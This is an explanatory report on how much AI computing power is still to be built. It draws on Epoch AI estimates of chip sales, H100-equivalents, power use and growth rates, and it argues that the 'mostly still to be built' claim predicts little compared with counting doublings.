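# How much of the computing power for training AI is still to be built, and what that means for AI progress

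## What does the claim say, and what is training compute?

"Compute" is the computing power that AI developers use to train models, to run the experiments that show them how to train, and to run finished models for users. It comes from specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and rival designs from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which companies install in data centers by the hundred thousand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The chips already in place can't sustain that growth for long. Many forecasts of AI progress therefore depend on the claim that most of the computing power that will train future models does not exist yet.

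### The claim and its versions

In its simplest form, the claim is that most of the AI chips that will exist in 2030 have not been made yet. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a background paper to a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, implies the same for the end of 2027. It estimates that the world's stock in early 2025 was equivalent to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips. It projects that better chips, and more of them, will increase the stock about 2.25 times a year, to 100 million by the end of 2027. On those numbers, nine-tenths of the 2027 stock did not exist in early 2025.

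Other people argue that current models were trained on an earlier and much smaller stock of chips, so the chips bought since then have not yet had their effect. Martin Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* made this case at the end of 2025. He started from Morgan Stanley's estimates of how many silicon wafers the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would put through the packaging step that nearly all leading AI chips need. The estimates rise from 117,000 wafers in 2023 to a million in 2026, and the total for 2023 through 2026 is about 4.4 times the total for 2023 and 2024. Newer chips also provide more computing power per wafer. After guessing which chips each company would ship, Alderson estimated that the world's AI capacity would grow roughly sixfold between 2024 and 2026. He then assumed that about 12 months pass between a chip's manufacture and a finished model. By this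 reckoning, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, two of the strongest models of late 2025, were trained on the 2024 stock.

Alderson calls these rough figures "napkin math". His totals for the world's computing speed are around 300 times lower than Epoch AI's chip counts imply, so only the ratios are useful. He also had no record of which chips trained those two models, and inferred their link to the 2024 stock from the delay alone.

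Another version of the claim is that the largest training runs for single models are still ahead. It became popular in 2025, after OpenAI used less compute in the first stage of training GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 had needed, and some observers concluded that scaling had ended. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, gave a more mundane explanation to Transformer, a publication about AI. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. If GPT-5 had followed the old trend, it would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations, which would have tied up at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, for months. He did not expect a run of that size until 2027.

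Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts it a little sooner, with the largest models trained using 1.3 × 10^27 operations in 2026, 2 × 10^28 in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031, about 170 times the 2026 figure. These are one person's estimates and depend on many assumptions about future hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects the same growth in terms of hardware. If past trends hold, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power.

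A reader can accept one version of the claim and doubt another. For example, the world's chips could multiply tenfold, but the largest training run would barely grow if developers used nearly all the new chips to serve users. No version on its own implies how much better a model gets when its developer trains it on more chips.

The claim matters for forecasting because models have become more capable as their training compute has grown, so forecasters often project capabilities from compute. If most of that compute is still to come, their projections hold only if the factories, electricity and money are available on schedule.

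### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of 100 H100s, which perform around 10^23 FLOP in total if they run for two months at 30% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Writers often confuse the two units. The "exaFLOPs" in Alderson's essay, for example, are a speed and should be written "exaFLOP/s" (10^18 operations per second).

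AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, or H100e. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists its peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip peaks at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 H100e. The roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at an Amazon campus in Indiana therefore count as 470,000 H100e.

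Those speeds are for numbers stored in 8 bits each. An H100 runs about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, which is why the example with 100 chips used 10^15. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit speeds because the major developers now widely train and run models in that format. The choice seldom changes the ranking much, since longer numbers slow most chips by the same proportion.

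A bigger weakness is that H100e measures theoretical peak speed. It leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and how fast chips can pass data to each other, both of which matter a great deal when a model is producing output. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an index that includes these two speeds. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

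### Training, experiments and inference

A training run is the computation that produces one model. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge quantities of text and other data. It now usually continues with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces the behavior that scored well. A model's "training compute" is the total FLOP of that run.

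Experiments are the other computing a developer does to get a better model: running small-scale trials, generating artificial training data, and training full models that it never releases. Experiments and training together make up research compute. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, usually for customers. Research compute and inference overlap a little, because in reinforcement learning the model has to produce attempts to be scored, and producing them is also inference. Alderson suspects that developers do some of this work when demand is low, on chips that serve customers at busier hours.

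The final training run is a small part of research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that it made up roughly 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. Their figures for two much smaller Chinese developers, whose stock market listings revealed their spending, are 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax. These are shares of dollars spent. The final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does.

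Inference competes with all of this for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research. You's objection to a 10^27 FLOP run in early 2025 was that, although OpenAI could have found the chips, the run would probably have taken around half of its fleet away from users and experiments for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible".

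### Chips sold, chips installed, chips one developer can use

Correct estimates of how much compute exists can differ severalfold because they count different things. Sales are the easiest to count, since chip designers report revenue. But a sold chip may still be in a warehouse or at a server manufacturer, and even once it is running, its owner may use it for something other than training.

Much of the computing power Google owns is not available for developing AI models. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s (5 million H100e), of which about 3.4 million were in operation. Google's cloud business used around half of that operating capacity, much of it for outside customers, and advertising, search and other products used part of the rest. That left perhaps 1.6 million H100e for Google DeepMind, the division that develops the company's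 most advanced models, to use for both inference and research. The estimate ranges from 1.0 to 2.6 million because Google does not publish the split and the analysts had to guess at parts of it.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative worldwide sales of AI chips at about 20 million H100e on the same date. About 16 million of those were operating if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI, which rents its chips from cloud companies, had about 1.7 million. A forecast of OpenAI's training compute that starts from worldwide chip sales therefore has to divide by about twelve, and then subtract the chips OpenAI uses to serve users.

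### Why people also count in gigawatts

Data center developers usually state the size of a site in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. The power supply limits how many chips a site can run, and developers have to arrange it years ahead, often before anyone has chosen the chips. Some developers disclose only power. OpenAI, for example, published its capacity in gigawatts, and Epoch AI had to work out the H100e from that.

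The conversion depends on the chip generation. An H100, with its share of the surrounding server and network equipment, draws about 1,450 watts by Epoch AI's figures, so a gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them. The GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. A gigawatt of GB200s therefore provides 1.21 million H100e, about 75% more computing than a gigawatt of H100s.

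Leading chips have been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so growth in power capacity understates growth in computing power. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's power capacity grew a little over ninefold, from 0.2 to 1.9 GW, while its computing power grew about seventeenfold, from around 100,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

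A data center's power figure may cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment, or the whole building including its cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so two accurate figures for the same site can differ by about a factor of two.

### From chip to finished model

A chip designer such as Nvidia books a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that still has to build it into servers. Epoch AI assumes that it then takes one and a half to six months before the chip is running in a data center, but says there is little detailed evidence. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in the spring of 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. But many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 waited months longer than planned in early 2025 because the racks had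 heating problems.

Training follows installation. Leaked data suggest that GPT-4's run took 90 to 100 days. Runs have since grown about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI, which also argues that a run of more than about nine months makes poor economic sense. The total wait ranges from under five months, for the shortest installation time and a run like GPT-4's, to 15 months, for two quarters of installation and a nine-month run. Testing and preparation for release add to this. Alderson's 12 months is a reasonable middle value.

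Some parts of a model can be much older than that. Nesov thinks GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, was probably built on the same pretraining run as GPT-4o, which would date that stage to late 2023 or very early 2024. Developers also train on a mix of chips from several years. By Epoch AI's count, for designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

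Lead time starts before the sale, with the decision to build, and ends when a model is in use. It is longer for larger projects. Epoch AI estimated it at about half a year for a developer that buys tens of thousands of GPUs, one to two years if the developer needs a new data center, and four to five years if the order is so large that someone has to build a new chip factory first.

The delay between the sale of chips and the release of a model trained on them matters because the world's stock of chips is growing quickly, and it tripled in 2025. At that pace, if a model comes out a year after its chips were sold, the stock on its release day is three times what it was at the sale.

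## How much AI computing power exists, and how fast is it growing?

Chip companies rarely say how many AI chips they sell, so figures for the world's stock and for sales growth are both estimates. The most detailed estimates of the stock come from Epoch AI, which infers them from company accounts and puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). According to an October 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This is the growth rate of sales, which is easy to mistake for that of the stock.

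### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold mainly from the company's revenue. Each quarter, Nvidia reports its data center revenue from computing hardware, excluding networking equipment. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI splits it among chip models, using executives' comments on earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. For an H100 or the upgraded H200 sold in 2024, it assumes a price of $25,000 to $32,000.

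Two figures from Nvidia provide a check on Epoch's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (H100s and H200s) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025, excluding China. (He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million, counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells. The shortfall on Blackwell matters more than the excess on Hopper because each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. Epoch suspects that its assumed prices are slightly too high, or that some of the sales were of cheaper variants.

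Estimating Google's chip count takes more steps because Google doesn't disclose how many of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) it buys. Its main supplier is Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, around 65% of it from custom processors. Epoch attributes roughly $12 billion to Google. To estimate the price per chip, Epoch adds up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging and applies Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at about 60%. At that margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Outside estimates of the TPU v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000, and a higher price means proportionally fewer chips for the same money.

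Epoch's largest known error was in its count of Amazon's chips. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on satellite images of two data centers and guesses about what share of the total they held. A month later Amazon disclosed that the number was 1.4 million. The correction removes about 0.7 million H100e, or about 5% of the world total that Epoch had just published. If Huang's number is right, Epoch had also undercounted Blackwell chips by about 1.2 million H100e, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

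Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates for Huawei, which differ widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. The disagreement barely affects the world total, because Epoch's own estimate for Huawei that year is only about half a million H100e.

Most of Epoch's uncertainty ranges for a single chip model in a single quarter extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the middle estimate. The world total is probably more reliable, because Nvidia makes up over 60% of it and Epoch has the best evidence for Nvidia. The total could still easily be off by 10% or so.

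### From 15 million to 20 million, and on to 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that release to January 8, 2026. By May, Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Most of the difference is because the January figures used Nvidia's accounts up to October 26 and Broadcom's up to November 2. They therefore left out most of the last quarter of 2025, when companies sold about 4 million H100e.

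Five hyperscalers owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that nearly three-quarters of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

These figures all count sales. An installation delay of one quarter cuts the total to the 16 million H100e in operation given earlier, and a delay of two quarters cuts it to 12 million. A short delay removes so much because so many of the chips are new, with the last quarter's sales making up a fifth of all the compute sold up to then. If the stock grows by a factor of *g* each year and installation takes *L* years, the share in operation is 1/*g*^*L*. With *g* = 3, a delay of one quarter leaves 76% of the stock in operation and a delay of two quarters leaves 58%, close to Epoch's estimates.

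As long as the delay stays the same length, it lowers the operating stock but doesn't change how fast the stock grows. If companies get faster at installing chips, as CoreWeave did in 2025, the operating stock grows faster than sales for a while. If power or buildings run short and chips sit in storage, the operating stock grows more slowly than sales.

Figures for 2026 are less certain. *Weekly*, a newsletter on the chip industry, quotes a New York Times article of July 29, 2026, which says Epoch counted about 20 million AI chips in data centers, with the number doubling roughly every nine months. That number matches Epoch's H100e total for the end of 2025, so the newspaper may have used the older figure and left out the unit. If so, the figure was well out of date by July.

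If quarterly sales started from 4 million H100e at the end of 2025 and kept growing 2.5 times a year, companies sold about 19 million more in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the total close to 40 million H100e by the end of September. This is a rough extrapolation, but it seems consistent with recent Broadcom shipments. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. The extrapolation implies worldwide sales of about 8 million H100e that quarter, so Broadcom's TPUs would be a quarter of the total. That share is plausible, given that Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

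### Why the published growth rates differ

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's computing capacity from AI chips had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. By October the headline rate was 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months. Someone who saw only these two headline rates might conclude that growth had dropped sharply during 2026.

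Most of the difference comes from the starting dates. Both rates describe quarterly sales, although the January headline was about "total available computing capacity". Sales grew little during 2022, from about 71,000 H100e in the second quarter to 91,000 in the fourth. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, Nvidia had the H100 ready, and sales reached about 530,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2023, nearly six times the level a year earlier. The January estimate fits a single exponential trend to the slow growth of 2022, the surge and everything after it. The October estimate starts in 2024, after the surge.

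The later rate is the better starting point for a forecast. Sales jumped sixfold in one year because a new kind of customer appeared and a new chip was available to sell to them, and a trend line can't predict when that will happen again. An older Epoch AI series, which covered only Nvidia, also showed the stock of computing power growing about 2.3 times a year since 2019. The choice of rate matters a lot over longer periods. Growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies sales by about 119 over four years, compared with 39 at 2.5 times a year.

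Epoch sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. Sales vary enough from quarter to quarter that steady growth could have produced the same numbers. The apparent slowdown could also reflect Nvidia's move between chip generations, since sales of the old generation tend to level off just before the new one arrives. Nvidia had begun to ship its new Rubin chips by October 2026, but its accounts up to July included no revenue from them. The evidence doesn't rule out a moderate slowdown, though, which would be hard to detect in only about ten quarters of data since the start of 2024.

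The stock can grow at a different rate from annual additions because it is the sum of all past additions (ignoring the few chips that owners have scrapped). Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. In round numbers, companies added 5 million H100e in 2024 and 13 million in 2025, and the 2025 additions took the stock from 7 million to 20 million.

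If additions had stayed at 13 million in 2026, the stock would still have risen by about two-thirds, to 33 million. If additions instead grew 2.5 times, to about 33 million, the stock would reach a little over 50 million, or 2.6 times its level a year earlier. As long as additions grow at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate approaches that same rate. When growth in additions slows, the stock's growth slows later and less sharply. The world's compute can therefore increase a lot in a year even if chip sales have already stopped growing.

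### More chips or faster chips?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* splits growth in computing power into growth in the number of chips and growth in the speed of each chip. In the leading AI supercomputers, each grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2025, so computing power, the product of the two, grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. BOND, an investment firm, reproduces this result in its slide deck *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

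Sales can be divided in the same way, but the split is much less even. The table applies this division to Epoch's January 2026 estimates for Nvidia, including the versions Nvidia made for China.

| Nvidia AI chips sold | Q3 2023 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.40 million | 1.07 million | 1.03 million |
| Computing power | 0.34 million H100e | 0.83 million H100e | 2.37 million H100e |
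| H100e per chip | 0.86 | 0.78 | 2.30 |
| Rated power of the chips | 0.25 GW | 0.66 GW | 1.27 GW |

Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, all of the growth came from selling more chips. Average speed per chip fell because a quarter of the chips were H20s, a version that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules and that counts as only 0.15 H100e. A year later, Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips, but their combined computing power was 2.9 times as high because Blackwell had replaced Hopper.

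Some of that gain in speed comes from putting more silicon in each chip. A Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon where an H100 has one, so factories can produce more silicon even when the number of chips stays flat. Counting wafers, as Alderson did, or pieces of silicon therefore measures factory output better than counting chips.

Google's chips went through a similar change. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total computing power, so the average chip was about 20% faster. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom started production shipments of a new version, the TPU 8i, in its fiscal third quarter. Epoch estimated in January that Google bought about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, almost the same number as a year later, but with only 0.8 million H100e of computing power. Broadcom's AI chip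 revenue was $16.7 billion in its latest fiscal third quarter, and it forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, although this includes networking chips and processors for other customers.

Over longer periods, individual chips improve more slowly than these jumps suggest. Their performance has grown by about 35% a year, based on the doubling time in Rahman (2024), *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Buyers get this improvement only when a new generation arrives, so growth in other years has to come from buying more chips.

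The growth can also be split into higher spending and more performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. If compute sold per year grows 2.5 times and performance per dollar grows 1.49 times, spending must grow about 1.7 times. That closely matches the growth in hyperscalers' capital spending, about 70% a year.

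So higher spending has contributed somewhat more to the growth than better chips have. The calculation is approximate, because the price study uses a slightly different measure of performance and starts a year earlier. Performance per dollar also depends on who is buying. Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, mainly because Google pays its supplier's price, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's much larger margin. Shifting spending toward companies' own chips would raise average performance per dollar even if no chip improved.

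The gains per watt are smaller. In the table, Nvidia's computing power grew 2.9 times in the last year shown while the rated power of the chips grew 1.9 times, so computing power per watt grew about 1.5 times, but a new generation of chips took over that year. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* describes a longer trend, in which efficiency doubled about every two years up to the H100. Blackwell chips fell short of that trend in 8-bit operations. The B200, the chip inside the GB200, performs about 48% more of these operations per watt than the H100, which came out two years earlier. Its successor, the B300, has the same 8-bit speed but a higher rated power, so its advantage over the H100 is only 26%. Savings elsewhere in the server make up some of the difference. GB200 systems provide about 75% more computing than H100 systems for the same power, as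 the earlier comparison by the gigawatt showed, but that is still closer to 30% a year than 40%.

How fast chips become more efficient affects how much new electricity the growth requires. If compute sold grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power needed for each year's new chips grows about 1.8 times a year. If efficiency improves by 30%, it grows 1.9 times, and the difference compounds each year.

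### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

H100e counts only peak speed, so it leaves out some real improvements. Nvidia's B200 and B300 both count as 2.5 H100e, although the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory and Epoch assumes it sells for $43,000, compared with $37,000 for the B200. The H200 counts the same as the H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Buyers pay extra for memory because it lets a chip serve large models faster. This is one reason Epoch's index of capacity for running AI agents has grown much faster than the count in H100e.

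The choice of number format rarely matters, but the B300 is an exception because its extra speed is in 4-bit arithmetic, which a count of 8-bit operations leaves out. Epoch AI's study of performance per dollar, which multiplies operations by the length of the numbers in bits, implies that the B300 is about 50% faster than the B200. By that measure, the world's stock at the end of 2025 would be roughly a tenth larger. Whether the larger figure is more appropriate depends on how many developers can use 4-bit numbers, and training is more sensitive to rounding errors than inference is. Some older chips have no 8-bit mode, so Epoch uses their 16-bit speed.

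Peak speed also overstates useful speed, as in the earlier example of H100s running at 30% of their peak. If chips always ran at the same fraction of their peak speed, this would not affect growth rates, but the fraction can change. Users are still learning to program new chips well, and when the stock is growing very fast, a large part of it is new. This makes useful compute somewhat lower than the H100e total suggests, but nobody has good data on how much lower.

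Epoch doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but this has little effect on its total. The chips in its data from 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If owners had scrapped all of them, the total at the end of 2025 would fall by only about 8%. Epoch also leaves out smaller designers such as Cerebras and Groq, and the chips Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, but it doesn't think including them would change the total much.

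The timing of sales causes more error over short periods, so estimates of growth are less reliable for a single quarter than for a year. Chips are installed some time after their sale is booked, and Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match the calendar. Epoch also assumes that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter, which smooths out the change in sales when a new generation of chips launches.

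### Ten gigawatts or thirty?

Epoch AI has also published two estimates of the electricity that the world's AI chips would need at the end of 2025, and they differ by a factor of three. The estimate in its January release was over 10 GW, about twice the average consumption of New York City. The estimate in a separate analysis was about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State.

The lower figure, 10 GW, is for the chips alone. Epoch multiplied the number of chips of each type by the maximum power the chip can draw continuously. For the higher figure, 30 GW, it did the same calculation and multiplied the result by 2.5 to include servers, networking, cooling and losses in power distribution. Dividing 30 GW by 2.5 gives 12 GW for the chips. The remaining difference between 10 and 12 GW is probably due to the last two months of 2025, which the January data mostly lacked and the later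 analysis filled in by extrapolation.

The multiplier is uncertain. Epoch based its figure of 2.5 on a data center full of GB200 servers. Its more general multiplier of about two gives a total of 24 GW.

Both figures overstate the power the chips were using, because they assume that every chip ever sold was installed and running at full power. If installation takes one or two quarters, between a fifth and two-fifths of the capacity was not yet operating, which reduces 30 GW to roughly 18 to 24 GW. Consumption was lower still, because chips rarely run at their maximum. By mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, AI computing was using tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State uses at its peak.

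## Under what growth rates is most of it still to be built?

Suppose the stock of AI chips grows by the same factor *g* every year. A stock of *S* today becomes *S* × *g*^*T* after *T* years, and today's chips then make up 1/*g*^*T* of it. The rest does not exist yet:

share still to be built = 1 − *g*^(−*T*)

The share still to be built depends only on the yearly growth factor, *g*, and the number of years, *T*, because the size of today's stock cancels out. It passes one-half once the stock has doubled (*g*^*T* = 2). If the stock triples every year, that takes less than eight months.

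Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The table applies the formula to the five years after that. The table and the scenarios that follow it are arithmetic based on that estimate, not forecasts by Epoch or anyone else.

| Growth of the stock per year | Doubling time | New after one year | New after five years | Stock at end of 2030 | Doublings in five years |
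|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times | 7 months | 71% | 99.8% | 9.1 billion H100e | 8.8 |
| 3 times | 8 months | 67% | 99.6% | 4.9 billion | 7.9 |
| 2.5 times | 9 months | 60% | 99% | 2.0 billion | 6.6 |
| 2.25 times | 10 months | 56% | 98% | 1.2 billion | 5.8 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 50% | 97% | 640 million | 5.0 |
| 1.5 times | 21 months | 33% | 87% | 150 million | 2.9 |
| 1.25 times | 37 months | 20% | 67% | 61 million | 1.6 |
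| 1.15 times | 60 months | 13% | 50% | 40 million | 1.0 |

The top four rates all have some basis in published work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates how much text the world's chips could produce, extrapolates growth of 3.4 times a year to 2032. The other three are the growth of the chip stock in 2025, the recent growth of chip sales and the rate assumed in AI 2027. At any of these rates, at least 98% of the chips that exist in 2030 would be built after 2025.

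The claim that most of this computing power is still to be built means little without a date, because it holds only if the stock doubles by then. Doubling takes growth of 100% over a single year, about 15% a year over five years, or about 7% a year over ten. Even 15% is very slow for this industry, so the claim doesn't require the stock to keep tripling every year. It is doubtful that tripling could continue for five years, since it would multiply the stock by 243, and factories, power companies and investors would all have to keep up.

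### What if sales stop growing?

If companies kept selling the same amount of computing power each year as in 2025, about 13.3 million H100e, they would add 67 million over five years. The total would be about 87 million at the end of 2030, and 77% of it would be new. A 10% error in the starting stock would change that share by only about two percentage points.

The share is so high because the stock was growing quickly just before sales went flat. If the stock tripled in the last year of growth, two-thirds of all chips were less than a year old at the end of it, so one and a half years of unchanged sales would match everything sold before. In general, this takes *g*/(*g* − 1) years, where *g* is the factor by which the stock grew in the last year before sales went flat. That is two years if the stock doubled and five if it grew by 25%.

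Flat sales of computing power would slow the growth of the stock more than flat spending would. Epoch AI notes that the stock can grow for years even if capital spending stops rising, partly because chips keep improving. It estimates that computing power per dollar improves by about 30% a year over the long run. At that rate, buyers who added 13.3 million H100e every year would spend 73% less on chips in 2030 than in 2025. If they kept spending constant, additions would rise by 30% a year and the stock would reach about 177 million H100e by the end of 2030, with 89% of it added after 2025. With the faster improvement of 49% a year that Epoch measured from 2023 on, the stock would reach about 277 million, with 93% added after 2025.

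Less than half of the 2030 stock would be new only if additions averaged under 4 million H100e a year, about as much as companies sold in the last quarter of 2025 alone. If sales instead shrank at a steady rate, they would have to fall 38% a year for five years.

That collapse did not begin in 2026. If sales kept to their recent trend, the stock was close to 40 million H100e by the end of September, and almost half of it had been added since the end of 2025. A prediction made at the end of 2025 that most of the chips of 2030 were still to be made has probably come true already, or will within weeks.

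Starting from 40 million H100e in September 2026 doubles the absolute amounts but leaves the percentages in the table unchanged, since they don't depend on the starting stock. Five years of sales at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, about 32 million H100e a year, would bring the stock to 200 million in September 2031, with 80% of it new. For less than half to be new, sales would have to average under 8 million a year, again about one quarter's sales at the starting pace. These numbers are less reliable than the ones for 2025 because the 2026 stock is an extrapolation.

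Counting chips in operation instead of chips sold makes the share still to be built a little higher. If chips start running half a year after they are sold, about 12 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. With flat sales, 80 million would be running five years later, and 85% of that would be new. But that 85% includes about 8 million H100e that had already left the factory by the end of 2025 and were waiting for installation. For those chips, only the data centers were still to be built.

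### Old chips wear out

All of these calculations assume that owners never scrap a chip. Epoch AI estimates that a typical Nvidia chip lasts between three and six years. If owners retire old chips, fewer of today's chips survive until 2030, so new chips make up a larger share of the total. The next table shows the effect in the flat-sales case, with every chip retired at the same age.

| Life of a chip | Stock at end of 2030 | Share that is new | Growth since end of 2025 |
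|---|---|---|---|
| No retirement | 87 million H100e | 77% | 4.3 times |
| 6 years | 80 million | 83% | 4.0 times |
| 5 years | 67 million | 100% | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | 40 million | 100% | 2.0 times |

Retiring old chips raises the share of the stock that is new but makes the stock smaller. If chips last three years, every chip in use at the end of 2030 will be new, but total computing power will be less than half what it would be without retirement. A large share still to be built doesn't necessarily mean that the stock will grow. If chips last exactly five years, sales of 4 million H100e a year would keep the stock at 20 million, and all of the 2030 stock would still have to be built.

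When chip sales are growing fast, it hardly matters how many old chips are retired. If sales grow 2.5-fold each year, chips from before 2026 would be only 1% of the stock in 2030, even if none had been retired.

### Why the claim predicts so little

The same claim would have been true in any recent year. By Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, the chips sold since the start of 2022 totaled about 0.3 million H100e at the end of that year, 1.6 million at the end of 2023 and 6.9 million at the end of 2024. Chips less than a year old therefore made up 82% of the stock at the end of 2023, 77% at the end of 2024 and about 66% at the end of 2025.

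The first of these percentages is too high, because the data leave out chips sold before 2022. But even if including those chips doubled the 2022 total, about 70% of the stock at the end of 2023 would have been added that year. The claim that most of the stock was still to come therefore held three times in a row over a horizon of just one year, which is its hardest test. Over the same period, the stock's annual growth fell from more than fivefold, on the incomplete data, to about threefold. Someone who knew only that most of the chips were still to come could not have told that growth was slowing.

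The claim is just as uninformative about the future size of the stock. The 2030 stock would be 80 times as large if it tripled every year as it would be if it grew by 25% a year, yet the claim is true in both cases. If the stock tripled every year instead of doubling, it would be more than seven times as large in 2030, but the share made up of new chips would rise by less than three percentage points, because that share is already near 100% when the stock doubles every year.

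If most of the computing power for training AI is still to be built, chip sales can't fall both steeply and for long, but there could still be more or less growth in the next five years than in the last five.

### Counting doublings

To gauge AI progress, it is better to count how many times the world's stock of computing power doubles, because capability has risen roughly with the logarithm of training compute. Each doubling therefore adds roughly the same gain, whether it takes a thousand extra chips or ten million. The world's stock is only a proxy for the compute used to train a single model, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

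If the stock doubles every year from the end of 2025, it grows 32-fold in five years. Companies add more than half of the new chips in the last of those years. But that year contributes only one of the five doublings, the same as the first year, when companies add one-sixteenth as many chips.

If sales stay flat, the stock grows 4.3-fold, or about 2.1 doublings. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because companies have to add twice as many H100e. The first takes a year and a half and adds 20 million, the second takes three years and adds 40 million, and a third would take six years.

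The gap between these two futures looks smaller when measured in doublings. The stock in 2030 is 7.4 times as large with annual doubling as with flat sales, but it has gone through only 2.4 times as many doublings. For someone interested in capability, a forecast that is off by a factor of seven in the number of chips may be off by fewer than three doublings.

Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the stock grew from 1.6 million to 20 million H100e, or 3.7 doublings in two years. If sales then stayed flat for five years, the stock would double only 2.1 more times, even though 77% of the chips in the 2030 stock would have been built after 2025. To exceed 3.7 doublings in those five years, the stock would have to grow by at least 1.66 times a year, much faster than the 1.15 times a year needed for most of the 2030 chips to be new. Constant spending would fall short of the faster rate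 if chips improved by 30% a year (3.1 doublings) and would just about reach it if they improved by 49% a year (3.8 doublings).

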